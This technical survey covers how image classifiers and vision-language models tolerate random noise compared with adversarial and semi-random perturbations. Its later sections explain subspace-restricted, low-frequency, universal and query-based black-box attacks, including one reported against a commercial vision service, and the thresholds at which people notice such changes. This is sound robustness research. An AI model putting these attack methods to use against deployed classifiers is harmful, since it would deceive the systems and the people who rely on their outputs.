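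Copying a pixel adds no information, but it makes averaging possible. If the noise on each of a pixel's 64 copies is independent, a classifier that averages them back into one pixel reduces the noise to an eighth of its strength. Its r* is also eight times larger than at the original size, as in the last row of the table. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say the strongly regularised networks behave as though they had recovered the original picture size, so these networks should tolerate stronger noise on the enlarged pictures. However, the experiment measured attacks and did not test this prediction with random noise.

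Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copying pixels doesn't add. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side. The pictures came from three collections: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made a picture. For each collection, they trained a network for every combination of four designs, four training or defence methods and the four picture sizes, making 192 networks in total.

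For every network, they searched for the smallest successful attack on each picture and reported the mean squared error that sufficed for 90% of pictures. This error fell as the pictures grew, and they conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct in higher dimensions. The mean squared error is the square of the per-pixel size, so it measures the attack as in the last column of the table above. Multiplying it by d and taking the square root gives the length, which is the relevant quantity for random noise:

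| Collection and network | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP with a small added classifier | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, MobileNet with adversarial training | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

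These are upper limits on r* for all but the most resistant tenth of the pictures, so the typical r* is smaller. Between 64 and 400 pixels, √d increases by a factor of 6.25. On Food-30, the attack length for the two ResNet-50 networks more than doubled but grew less than √d did, which puts them between the middle and last rows of the earlier table. The pictures therefore became easier to attack per pixel. If the networks' boundaries are nearly flat, however, they should tolerate random noise more than twice as strong on each pixel value at 400 pixels as at 64.

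On ResynthDB the lengths fell. For the adversarially trained MobileNet they fell to about a third, so its tolerance to noise per pixel should have fallen too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension has a stronger effect when the classifier relies on weak cues. The traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably fine details, which shrinking a picture to 64 pixels would mostly erase. A network trained on large pictures can use these details, which makes it vulnerable to small changes in them.

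CLIP's preprocessing resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so the network's input dimension is the same in all four columns of the CLIP row. The row therefore shows the effect of the detail in the original picture and of the resizing, but not of a larger network input. Resizing also changes the length of a perturbation. A smooth perturbation becomes 3.5 times as long when resizing enlarges a 64-pixel picture to 224 pixels, and 0.56 times as long when it shrinks a 400-pixel picture. Measured at the network's input, the lengths for smooth perturbations would be about 0.51, 0.37, 0.23 and 0.16, so they would decrease across the columns instead of increasing.

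None of the 192 networks was tested on random noise, so the results of Kim and colleagues remain the direct test of how image size affects noise tolerance. Their best-known pair of models is a base transformer at two image sizes. Noise lowered its accuracy from 81.8% to 60.9% at 224 pixels and from 84.2% to 54.9% at 384 pixels. The 384-pixel version was more accurate on clean images but six points less accurate on noisy ones.

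This pair is not typical. The main table contains twelve pairs of transformers that differ in picture size. In all twelve, the version for larger pictures was more accurate without noise but lost more accuracy when noise was added. With noise, it was less accurate than its counterpart in nine pairs and more accurate in three, but the median difference was only about 0.3 points. For most of these networks, noise therefore roughly cancelled the advantage of larger pictures.

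How to explain even this depends on whether Kim and colleagues added the noise before or after resizing the photographs. They state the strength of the noise but not the order, though their theorem on picture size assumes that the noise came first. Shrinking a noisy picture with proper filtering averages neighbouring pixels, so a reduction from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy, or 58% of the standard deviation. If the noise did come first, the smaller networks simply received cleaner pictures.

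If the noise was added after resizing, both versions had the same σ, but the larger image held 2.9 times as many independent measurements of the same scene, an advantage its network didn't use. Shrinking that image to 224 pixels would have cut the noise to 58% of its strength, and the result could have gone to the smaller network, which scored 60.9% even with the full noise. A controlled test would add the noise at a fixed stage and report σ at the network's input. Without such a test, we can't tell from these pairs whether r* rises or falls with image size in these transformers.

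### Noise in recent benchmarks

Most studies of accuracy in noise use ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Its published code sets σ for Gaussian noise from 0.08 at the mildest of five severity levels to 0.38 at the strongest. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy visibly declined from the third level for Gaussian noise and from the fourth for shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor. *SwordBench* leaves out the fifth level because the damage often hides the object and makes classification "impractical". Yet the best transformer in Kim and colleagues' main table labelled 77.5% of the pictures correctly, with noise that covered this level and went somewhat beyond it.

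*LAION-C* (2025) raises a different objection to the older benchmark, ImageNet-C. Models now train on huge collections of web images, where blur and digital damage are common, so a good score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with its distortions. Ordinary noise on photographs is one of these familiar distortions, so high accuracy on it doesn't guarantee tolerance of distortions absent from the training data.

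*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) ran a similar test on a recent model that answers everyday questions about photographs. With Gaussian noise at three increasing severities, accuracy was 59.3%, 60.9% and 58.3%. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure increased over the same three steps, so differences of a few points probably don't reflect the damage to the picture. Many everyday questions also require only the broad contents of a scene, which survive noise well.

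Noise does more harm when the answer depends on detail. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on pictures of closely related categories with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On one set of pictures, a linear classifier using the model's internal features scored 85.6% without noise, and 80.2%, 75.5% and 71.8% with noise on 5%, 10% and 15% of pixels. At 15%, accuracy fell by 5 and 22 points on the other two sets. For mid-grey pixels, 15% noise has a per-pixel size of about 0.19, slightly below the weakest noise in the tests on timm models.

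When Qwen2.5-VL answered multiple-choice questions about the same first set of pictures, its accuracy fell by 8 points instead of 14. Choosing among a few options requires a coarser distinction than choosing among all the categories, so the noise has to move the picture farther to change the answer. The test format can therefore change the measured tolerance even if the network processes images in the same way.

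Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also made errors on noisy images that it didn't make on clean ones. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) asked it four groups of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Gaussian noise of strength 50 (a σ of about 0.2 if the unit is brightness levels) turned between 7% and 37% of its answers from right to wrong, compared with between 12% and 26% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Blur caused more of these errors than noise in every group for both models, though the strengths of blur and noise aren't on a common scale.

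*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also does not list noise among the most harmful corruptions for Gemma3-12B and InternVL3.5-4B, two models with public weights. On university-level questions with diagrams and photographs, blur, elastic distortion and resampling lowered accuracy the most, by about 9 to 11 points at the strongest settings. On pictures that contain text, the difference may arise because these distortions shift or merge the strokes of printed letters, while random noise leaves the letters' positions and outlines intact.

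Accuracy can hide some of the changes that noise causes. Noise may carry a picture over a decision boundary and change its label from wrong to right, which raises accuracy. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models with 19 kinds of corruption and found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy in this way. In other cases the answer stayed the same but the model assigned it less probability. The researchers chose test questions whose predictions respond to corruption, so these effects are probably rarer in ordinary use. A measurement of the noise ratio would include every label change, even those from wrong to right.

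### Comparisons with human viewers

Early comparisons found that people recognized noisy images much more accurately than networks did. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance under Visual Distortions*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked people and networks to tell dog breeds apart. The networks matched or beat people on good-quality pictures but did much worse than people when the pictures were noisy or blurred. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found a similar result with 16 everyday categories and twelve kinds of distortion. Their viewers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which makes the comparison with a network's single pass fairer but understates how well people can do with more time.

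By 2021 the gap in accuracy between networks and people had narrowed. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*, by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, compared 52 networks with 90 people over more than 85,000 laboratory trials. The best networks, most of them trained on very large datasets, matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets of distorted images. In such tests, the best models are no longer "distinctly subhuman", the phrase Ford and colleagues used in 2019 for classifiers in Gaussian noise.

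The LAION-C study extended the comparison to distortions designed to be unfamiliar to models trained on web images. Across 11,400 laboratory trials, the best models often outperformed even the best human observers. The distortions were artificial patterns and occlusions, not Gaussian noise, so the result is only indirect evidence about noise. It still makes a general human advantage on damaged images unlikely.

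Models and people can be equally accurate and still make different errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 laboratory data to compare the errors at matched levels of difficulty. The data cover 65 conditions, each a type of distortion at a certain strength, with four people per condition. Xu and colleagues ranked the conditions by how far human accuracy fell below its level on clear pictures. People did no better than chance in 11 conditions, and the reanalysis excludes the hardest conditions because there is no reliable human performance to compare with.

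A scale based on human accuracy puts noise, blur and low contrast in the same units, whereas σ measures only noise. The same σ may also have little effect on people's accuracy with one set of pictures but leave them unable to recognize those in another. The human scale still depends on the viewers, the viewing time and the categories in the experiment.

The models were usually more accurate than people on clear or lightly distorted pictures. Xu and colleagues also measured error consistency, the extent to which two observers fail on the same pictures. In moderate uniform noise, which adds a random value from a fixed range to each pixel, the errors of convolutional networks matched people's fairly well, and better than those of vision transformers did. In strong uniform noise, the consistency between convolutional networks and people dropped almost to zero. People's errors were still consistent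 with one another, so the pictures must have retained some information that people used and these networks did not.

Across strong distortions in general, transformers and models trained on captioned images made more human-like errors than convolutional networks. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other. The comparison included CLIP and BLIP but none of the large question-answering models of 2025 and 2026. Nobody appears to have compared those models' errors in noise with human errors in this way.

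## Noise confined to a few dimensions

In semi-random noise, an attacker searches the subspace spanned by m randomly chosen directions for the worst perturbation. This lowers the noise ratio from about √d to about √(d/m). For a 224 × 224 colour picture and m = 1,505, one hundredth of d, the ratio falls from 388 to 10. Random noise within the same subspace does not lower the ratio unless the subspace contains directions to which the classifier is unusually sensitive.

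### Why a search needs less noise

Suppose that the boundary is flat and that an attacker can combine four random perpendicular directions in the image's space of d = 150,528 dimensions. A step of length 1 along any one of them typically moves the image only 1/√d, or about 0.0026, towards or away from the boundary. The attacker reverses the directions that lead away and takes a step of ½ along each of the four. The combined step still has length √(4 × ¼) = 1, but it moves the image 4 × ½ × 0.0026 = 0.0052 towards the boundary. That is twice as far as a step along one direction, so the attacker can reach the boundary with a step half as long. With m directions, the required length falls by a factor of about √m.

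The best combination relies most on the directions that lean most strongly towards the boundary. The classifier's weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and the best combination points along P_S w, the part of w that lies within the subspace S. The length needed is

t = r* · ‖w‖ / ‖P_S w‖

Each of the m perpendicular directions holds 1/d of ‖w‖² on average, as in the proof for a single random line, so together they hold m/d of it. The projection P_S w is therefore about √(m/d) times as long as w, which makes the noise ratio about √(d/m).

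Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues puts limits on the variation around this value. For an affine classifier with L classes,

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r* ≤ t ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r*

with a probability of at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. For general m, the constants are

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))))

Both approach 1 as m grows, because the combined share of ‖w‖² in many directions varies less, relative to its size, than the share in a single direction. The table gives the limits for 1,000 classes, a 224 × 224 colour picture and δ = 0.0001, which makes the guaranteed probability 80%.

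| Subspace dimension m | Predicted noise ratio √(d/m) | Limits from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 77 to 6.4 million |
| 10 | 123 | 56 to 508 |
| 1,505 (0.01d) | 10 | 9.3 to 10.9 |
| 150,528 (d) | 1 | exactly 1 |

At m = 0.01d, both limits are within 9% of the prediction. The limits for m = 10 are wider than necessary. With a single rival class, the ratio lies between 91 and 195 for 90% of ten-dimensional subspaces.

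Because of the square root, a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions makes the perturbation only ten times longer. If r* is 0.2, the perturbation found at m = 0.01d has a length of 2, or 0.005 per pixel value, which is a little more than one brightness level in an 8-bit file.

### Random draws from a subspace

Without a search, the extra directions give no advantage. If the half steps along the four directions in the example have random signs, their movements towards and away from the boundary partly cancel, leaving a typical net movement of 0.0026, the same as along one direction. The noise ratio therefore stays at about √d for every m.

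A particular subspace, such as the set of all smooth patterns, may be more dangerous or less. Franceschi and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this case. It applies to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, a table that gives the variance of the noise on each pixel value and how the noise on different values varies together. They scale Σ so that the variances add up to 1, which makes the mean squared length of the noise 1. For an affine classifier with two classes and an error rate μ below one third, the noise ratio lies between

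F / √(2 ln(1/μ)) and F / √(1 − √(3μ)), where F = ‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖

and √Σ is the matrix whose square is Σ. At μ = 1%, the limits are 0.33F and 1.10F.

The factor F is larger when less of the noise points towards the boundary. Along the shortest path to the boundary, the noise is a single Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 1/F, so the exact ratio at a 1% error rate is 0.43F. Independent noise of equal strength on every value gives F = √d.

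Suppose the noise has equal strength in m perpendicular directions and none in the others, and these m directions account for a fraction s of ‖w‖². Then F = √(m/s). Searching the same directions finds a perturbation 1/√s times as long as r*. This is shorter than the random noise by a factor of √m, regardless of how closely the subspace aligns with w.

| Subspace of a 224 × 224 colour picture | Share s of ‖w‖² | Noise ratio for a search | Factor F for random noise |
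|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random dimensions | 0.66% | 12 | 388 |
| 1,000 dimensions that hold half of ‖w‖² | 50% | 1.4 | 45 |
| 100 dimensions that hold half of ‖w‖² | 50% | 1.4 | 14 |
| Any dimensions perpendicular to w | 0 | no limit | no limit |

If r* is 0.2, independent noise causes 1% errors at about 22 brightness levels per pixel value, while noise in the 1,000 well-aligned dimensions does so at about 2.5 levels. Low-dimensional noise is therefore dangerous only if its subspace lines up with w, or with the gradient in a deep network. Franceschi and colleagues expect F to stay near √d for typical weights, because each direction of the noise then holds about 1/d of ‖w‖². The network tolerated noise on white pixels better than this predicts, probably because its output depended little on the background.

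### Subspaces that work for many images

In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so a subspace may contain much of it for some images and little for others. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) therefore call a subspace "adversarially viable" if, for all but a share δ of images, the gradient's projection onto it has at least a fraction α of the gradient's full length.

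Random subspaces are provably viable with α slightly below √(m/d). For a 224 × 224 colour image and m = 1,505, the gradient's projection onto the subspace is typically 0.1 times as long as the gradient itself, and it is at least 0.09 times as long in about 99.9% of cases.

An attacker who has collected gradients from many images can do much better. The eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the gradient directions vary along them. Let s_k be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. On average, the subspace spanned by the first k eigenvectors contains at least a fraction s_k of the gradient's squared length. The share of images with less than a fraction α of their gradient's length in the subspace is therefore at most (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²). With s_k = 0.9, at least 87% of images have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace.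 If the boundary is flat, a search within the subspace needs a perturbation of length at most 2r* for those images.

Curvature also limits the guarantees for small subspaces. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the gradient has length at least β and changes by at most K per unit of distance. Their guarantee then covers only perturbations of length at most αβ/K and images whose estimated distance to the boundary is at most α²β/(2K). For a random subspace, α² is about m/d, so this maximum boundary distance shrinks in proportion to m. The permissible curvature in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues shrinks at the same rate.

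Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on a LeNet trained to tell handwritten zeros from eights. One-step attacks within random subspaces always fooled the network on at least as many images as the bounds guaranteed. The largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance was far larger than the rest. A single perturbation along its eigenvector fooled the network on a share of new images that grew rapidly with the perturbation's length.

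### Searches in random subspaces of deep networks

The measurements on LeNet, VGG-F and VGG-19 agreed with √(d/m) to within 10% on average. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the relation differently. They fixed the maximum perturbation length ε, ran a PGD attack on each image within a new random subspace, and counted the images that the network misclassified. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, the last tested on 10,000 photographs.

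If the relation holds, the success rate should depend on ε and m only through the product ε√(m/d). Godfrey and colleagues plotted the success rate against this product, and the curves for different m nearly coincided. An attacker who controls 50 of 500 sensor readings should then succeed about as often as one who controls all 500 but is limited to perturbations 0.32 times as long.

They also limited the largest change to any pixel value instead of the Euclidean length, and the curves coincided when plotted against ε · m/d. Each pixel value that the attacker may alter contributes up to ε times the size of its weight, so the total effect is proportional to the number of values altered. An attacker who can alter only a tenth of them therefore needs changes ten times as large, although the Euclidean length grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. For a limit on the p-norm, the exponent of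 m/d is 1/q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The rule fit the results somewhat less well when the limit was on the sum of the absolute changes (p = 1).

Godfrey and colleagues report that attack success drops substantially only when the attacker controls less than about 10% of the dimensions. The formula contains no threshold at 10%, so this figure depends on the perturbation lengths ε they allowed. With a smaller ε, the drop would begin at a larger share of the dimensions.

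With some standard step sizes, the attack stopped well short of the maximum allowed length, which would have made the network look more robust than it was. Godfrey and colleagues therefore scaled each step to that maximum and, where necessary, to m.

The ImageNet experiments used subspaces formed from randomly chosen pixel values rather than from random mixtures of all values. Such subspaces capture m/d of the squared gradient on average, but the share could vary greatly between subspaces if the network relied on only a few pixels. The curves agree closely, which suggests that ResNet50's sensitivity is spread over many pixel values, as the noise tests on VGG-19 also implied.

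Fawzi and colleagues also formed a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes in the picture, with d/m about 228. The search then set the brightness of each copy. The combined message was too faint to notice, but it made the network label the picture "pineapple".

For a random subspace of this size, the predicted noise ratio is √228, or about 15. Fawzi and colleagues give no measured ratio, and they acknowledge that the example departs from their theory, which assumes random subspaces. They suggest that the theory holds approximately when a subspace is statistically close to a random one. Printed words have broad strokes and sharp edges that random noise lacks, so their subspace may capture more or less of the gradient than a random one would.

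### Low-frequency patterns

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly and form smooth patches, while high-frequency waves form fine detail. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted attacks on a ResNet-50 to the lowest frequencies. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 28 × 28 waves for each of the three colours, or 2,352 dimensions, 1/64 of the total.

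They report the mean squared error of the perturbations that an attack with access to the gradients found. Taking the square root of the ratio of these errors gives the relative length:

| Search space | Success rate | Length relative to the full-space attack | Prediction for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 dimensions | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 low-frequency dimensions | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
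| 588 low-frequency dimensions | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 low-frequency dimensions | 56% | 2.4 | 32 |

Taken at face value, the second row means that the 2,352 dimensions contain about 40% of the squared gradient, compared with 1.6% for a random subspace of that size. The last row probably looks better than it should, because the average includes only successful attacks and so leaves out the images that were hardest to fool.

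However, the full-space attack may not have come close to r*. Its perturbations have a root-mean-square length of about 2.0, roughly ten times the typical adversarial distance measured on CaffeNet, an older ImageNet network. If it overshot r* by a larger factor than the low-frequency attack overshot its own minimum, the ratio of 1.6 is too small.

A test with random noise avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues drew random perturbations of fixed length from low-frequency subspaces of several sizes and added them to 1,000 photographs. Noise from the 2,352-dimensional subspace changed labels most often, and noise from the full space least often. If every subspace held only its proportional share of the gradient, all of them would have changed labels about equally often. The low frequencies must therefore hold more than their share for this network, unless curvature accounts for the difference.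 If the 2,352-dimensional subspace held 40% of the squared gradient, the factor F for noise within it would be about 77 instead of 388.

The advantage comes from which subspace is chosen, not from its small size. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high and randomly selected frequencies, with the same number of dimensions in each group. One setting kept 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 frequencies, or 18.3%. Across 1,000 test images, the low-frequency attacks always succeeded more often than the others.

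The low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one against NasNet, a network with ordinary training. It did better against an adversarially trained network when the attacker could take only one step or when the attack had to produce a chosen label. A perfect search of the whole space can never do worse than a search of part of it, so these gains show that the unrestricted search was incomplete, not that the nearest error lies among the low frequencies.

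In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave pattern at a time to images, at a fixed strength and with a random sign, and measured the error rate. Networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some single patterns raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90% without being tailored to individual images.

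If a flat boundary separates two classes, adding a pattern with a random sign can change at most half of the labels, because the other half of the time it moves the image away from the boundary. An error rate above 90% therefore requires either a curved boundary or other classes in both directions from the image. With 1,000 classes, there are likely to be other classes in both directions.

These results and those of Guo and colleagues seem to conflict because "low frequency" covers different ranges in the two studies. Guo and colleagues' 2,352-dimensional subspace includes waves with up to about 14 cycles across the picture, which is close to the maximum of 16 for a CIFAR-10 picture, 32 pixels wide. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues mapped frequencies up to 31 cycles, far below the maximum of 112 for a picture 224 pixels wide. Both sets of results are consistent with a ResNet-50 that tolerates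 the smoothest patterns but is sensitive to patterns with several cycles across the picture.

The subspace in which noise does the most harm also depends on training. Yin and colleagues restricted Gaussian noise to the 3 × 3 lowest frequencies of each colour channel in CIFAR-10 images, which leaves 27 dimensions. With this noise, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as networks trained on noisy or adversarial images. At high frequencies, the ordinary network was by far the worst of the three. Fog and changes in contrast mostly alter low frequencies, so natural disturbances don't necessarily affect the frequencies where an ordinary network is weakest.

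### One perturbation for many images

For a single image, an attacker can build a well-aligned subspace by collecting perturbations that already fool the network, as Paiton and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. If a 50-dimensional subspace of this kind held all of ‖w‖² and the boundary were flat, F would be √50, or about 7. Paiton and colleagues probably underestimated the distances to the boundary along random directions in such subspaces, because they left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, they left out up to 60% of directions. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that worst-case perturbations for a vision transformer also concentrate in relatively few directions.

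Shifting an image in some directions changes the label of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single perturbation that does this in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Their algorithm starts from zero and goes through 10,000 training pictures. Whenever the current perturbation fails on a picture, DeepFool finds the shortest addition that would carry that picture across the boundary. The algorithm adds it and shrinks the total if it exceeds the allowed length. It repeats these passes until the perturbation fools the desired share of the set.

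The perturbations had a maximum length of 2,000 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is 7.8 on a scale of 0 to 1 and about 4% of the average picture's length. On new ImageNet pictures, they changed 82% (GoogLeNet) to 90% (VGG-16) of the labels, depending on the network.

To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations for many images on CaffeNet and looked for directions that they shared. They extracted the 100 strongest shared directions, drew a random perturbation from the subspace these span, and tested it on other images. At a length of 2,000, the results were:

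| Perturbation on CaffeNet | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole space | 10% |
| Random direction in the 100-dimensional shared subspace | 38% |
| Universal perturbation found by the algorithm | 85% |

Confining the noise to the shared subspace nearly quadrupled the share of changed labels, without any further search. Searching for the best direction more than doubled that share again.

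For most of the images, √d · r* was about 20,000, ten times the length of these perturbations. The flat-boundary formula therefore predicts that a perturbation in a random direction would almost never change a typical image's label, so the 10% whose labels did change presumably had a much smaller r*. If the 100 shared directions held half of ‖w‖², F would be 14, and a random perturbation within them of length 2,000, or about 39r*, would cross a single flat boundary in 36% of draws. The agreement with the measured 38% is suggestive, but the share of ‖w‖² in those directions is unknown, r* varies between images, and the measurement used one random perturbation.

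Curvature may contribute too. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that the decision boundaries of CaffeNet and a LeNet bent strongly towards the image along universal perturbations, although the algorithm that finds these perturbations does not select for curvature. The paper describes universal perturbations as random vectors from a shared subspace in which the boundary bends this way. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinary networks tend, on average, to curve away from the image, but they used separate subspaces for each image rather than directions shared by many images.

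Dohmatob and colleagues offer a theoretical case in which even random directions are universal. If a class fills a high-dimensional ball evenly, nearly all its points lie very close to the surface, and a small shift in any direction moves most of them outside. If the ball's width equalled the typical norm of an ImageNet image, a random shift of norm 2,000 would move practically every point outside. A random shift of that size changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, so evenly filled balls are a poor model of the regions around photographs.

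### How much the search has to know

Fawzi and colleagues describe semi-random noise in a small subspace as "mostly random and only mildly adversarial". This describes the choice of subspace well but understates the effect of searching within it.

Searching ten random directions reduces the necessary length by a factor of about √10. A single random perturbation has a 0.08% chance of pointing that strongly towards a flat boundary, so the search does about as well as the best of 1,300 random draws. At m = 0.01d, the search needs a length of only about 10r*, which a random draw practically never matches.

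The search also needs information about the classifier. If the attacker can calculate gradients and the boundary is flat, a single gradient shows how strongly each direction in the subspace points towards the boundary. Guo and colleagues state that attacks with full access to a ResNet can succeed with as few as 10 gradients.

An attacker without gradients has to query the classifier with altered pictures. If an affine classifier with two classes returns its score, one query for the original picture and one for each direction are enough. The number of queries then grows as m, while the perturbation's length shrinks as 1/√m:

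| Directions searched | Queries | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 123 |
| 100 | 101 | 39 |
| 1,505 | 1,506 | 10 |
| 150,528 | 150,529 | 1 |

Halving the length takes about four times as many queries. Real attacks may need more, because the boundary is curved and many services return only a label.

Guo and colleagues report that earlier attacks without gradients needed 10,000 to 100,000 queries per ImageNet picture. One of these, the boundary attack, uses only the labels. It starts from a heavily altered picture that already has a wrong label and moves back towards the original in random steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. When Guo and colleagues drew the steps from low-frequency patterns, the attack needed a median of about 1,000 queries, a quarter of the number needed without that restriction. They also fooled Google's Cloud Vision service with 1,000 queries.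 An attacker who knows a well-aligned subspace therefore needs many fewer queries, but still has to search.

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and then add it to new pictures without querying the network. Computing it doesn't require access to the target network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation for VGG-19, changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels, and added it to pictures for five other networks. It changed between 54% and 74% of the labels those networks assigned.

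## Whether people can see the perturbations

Fawzi and colleagues note that a search through a random hundredth of an image's dimensions finds a label-changing perturbation only ten times as long as the adversarial distance r*. They add that a change of this size "might still not be perceptible in complex visual tasks". If they are right, someone could fool a classifier with an almost entirely random perturbation that nobody notices, and tolerance of purely random noise would be less reassuring. Tests with human viewers suggest that the claim holds for large photographs when r* is around 0.2, a typical value for an older ImageNet network. It fails for small pictures with the same r*, and for classifiers with a much larger r*.

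### The average change to each pixel value

For a flat boundary, the smallest label-changing perturbation within m random directions has a length of about √(d/m) · r*. Dividing by √d gives its per-pixel size, and d cancels:

per-pixel size ≈ r* / √m

With m fixed, a larger picture requires a longer perturbation, which is spread over more values, so the average change to each value stays the same.

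Engineers often measure noise by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares it with the full range of pixel values on a logarithmic scale. If black is 0 and full brightness is 1, the PSNR in decibels (dB) is −20 log₁₀ of the noise's per-pixel size, so halving the noise raises the PSNR by 6 dB. The table gives per-pixel sizes in 8-bit brightness levels, and its noise ratios are for a 224 × 224 colour picture.

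| Directions searched (m) | Noise ratio | Levels, r* = 0.02 | Levels, r* = 0.2 | Levels, r* = 1 | PSNR, r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 5.1 | 51 | 255 | 14 dB |
| 10 | 123 | 1.6 | 16 | 81 | 24 dB |
| 160 | 31 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 20 | 36 dB |
| 1,505 | 10 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 46 dB |
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.7 | 66 dB |

The claim about imperceptibility concerns a fixed share of the dimensions, so the per-pixel size depends on d. If m is one hundredth of d, this size is 10r*/√d. With r* = 0.2, that is 1.3 levels for a 224 × 224 colour picture but 9 levels for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 values.

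For r* = 0.2, saving the picture in 8 bits would preserve most of the perturbation at m = 1,505, but less of the worst-case perturbation, which is much fainter.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the effect of m with their photograph of a cauliflower. They describe the purely random noise as "clearly perceptible" and the semi-random noise with m = 10 as "much less perceptible". By the formula, the second perturbation is √10 (about 3.2) times weaker, but at r* = 0.2 it still amounts to 16 levels per pixel value. They judged visibility by eye and ran no study with viewers. The cauliflower's rough surface also hides noise better than a clear sky would.

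### Detection thresholds

A semi-random perturbation looks almost exactly like ordinary random noise, even though a search chose it. To reach a flat boundary, it must have a component of length r* along the shortest path. When m = 0.01d, its total length is 10r*, so this component makes up only 1% of the squared length, and the other 99% points in a random direction. Measurements of how well people detect white noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, should therefore apply to it.

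*A psychophysical performance-based approach to the quality assessment of image processing algorithms* (Baker, Summers and colleagues, 2022) measured this threshold on greyscale natural photographs. Observers saw two different photographs for a tenth of a second each and had to choose the one with added noise. The threshold was the noise level at which they chose correctly 75% of the time.

Baker and colleagues give this threshold as a PSNR of about 18 dB. Their scale appears to be half the usual one, because the PSNR in their graph falls by only half a decibel, rather than a full decibel, for every decibel of added noise. On the usual scale, the threshold would be about 36 dB, or 4 brightness levels. When they showed one observer the same photograph with and without noise, the noise thresholds were 1.8 dB lower on average, or about 3.3 levels.

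Only three people took part, and all of them were or became authors on the paper. The researchers had halved the contrast of the photographs to make room for the noise, which probably made the noise easier to see. Looking longer or magnifying the picture would lower the threshold, and viewing from farther away would raise it.

A larger survey points to a similar threshold for attacks. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people looked at photographs of birds and said whether someone had altered them. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. People were poor at detecting the changes at the lower limits, but they detected them more than half of the time at 4 levels and more than 80% of the time at 8.

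These viewers knew what to look for because the researchers had first shown them examples of altered and unaltered pictures. Each person also saw five versions of every photograph during the survey, so they could compare them from memory. Someone who isn't expecting an attack would probably notice less.

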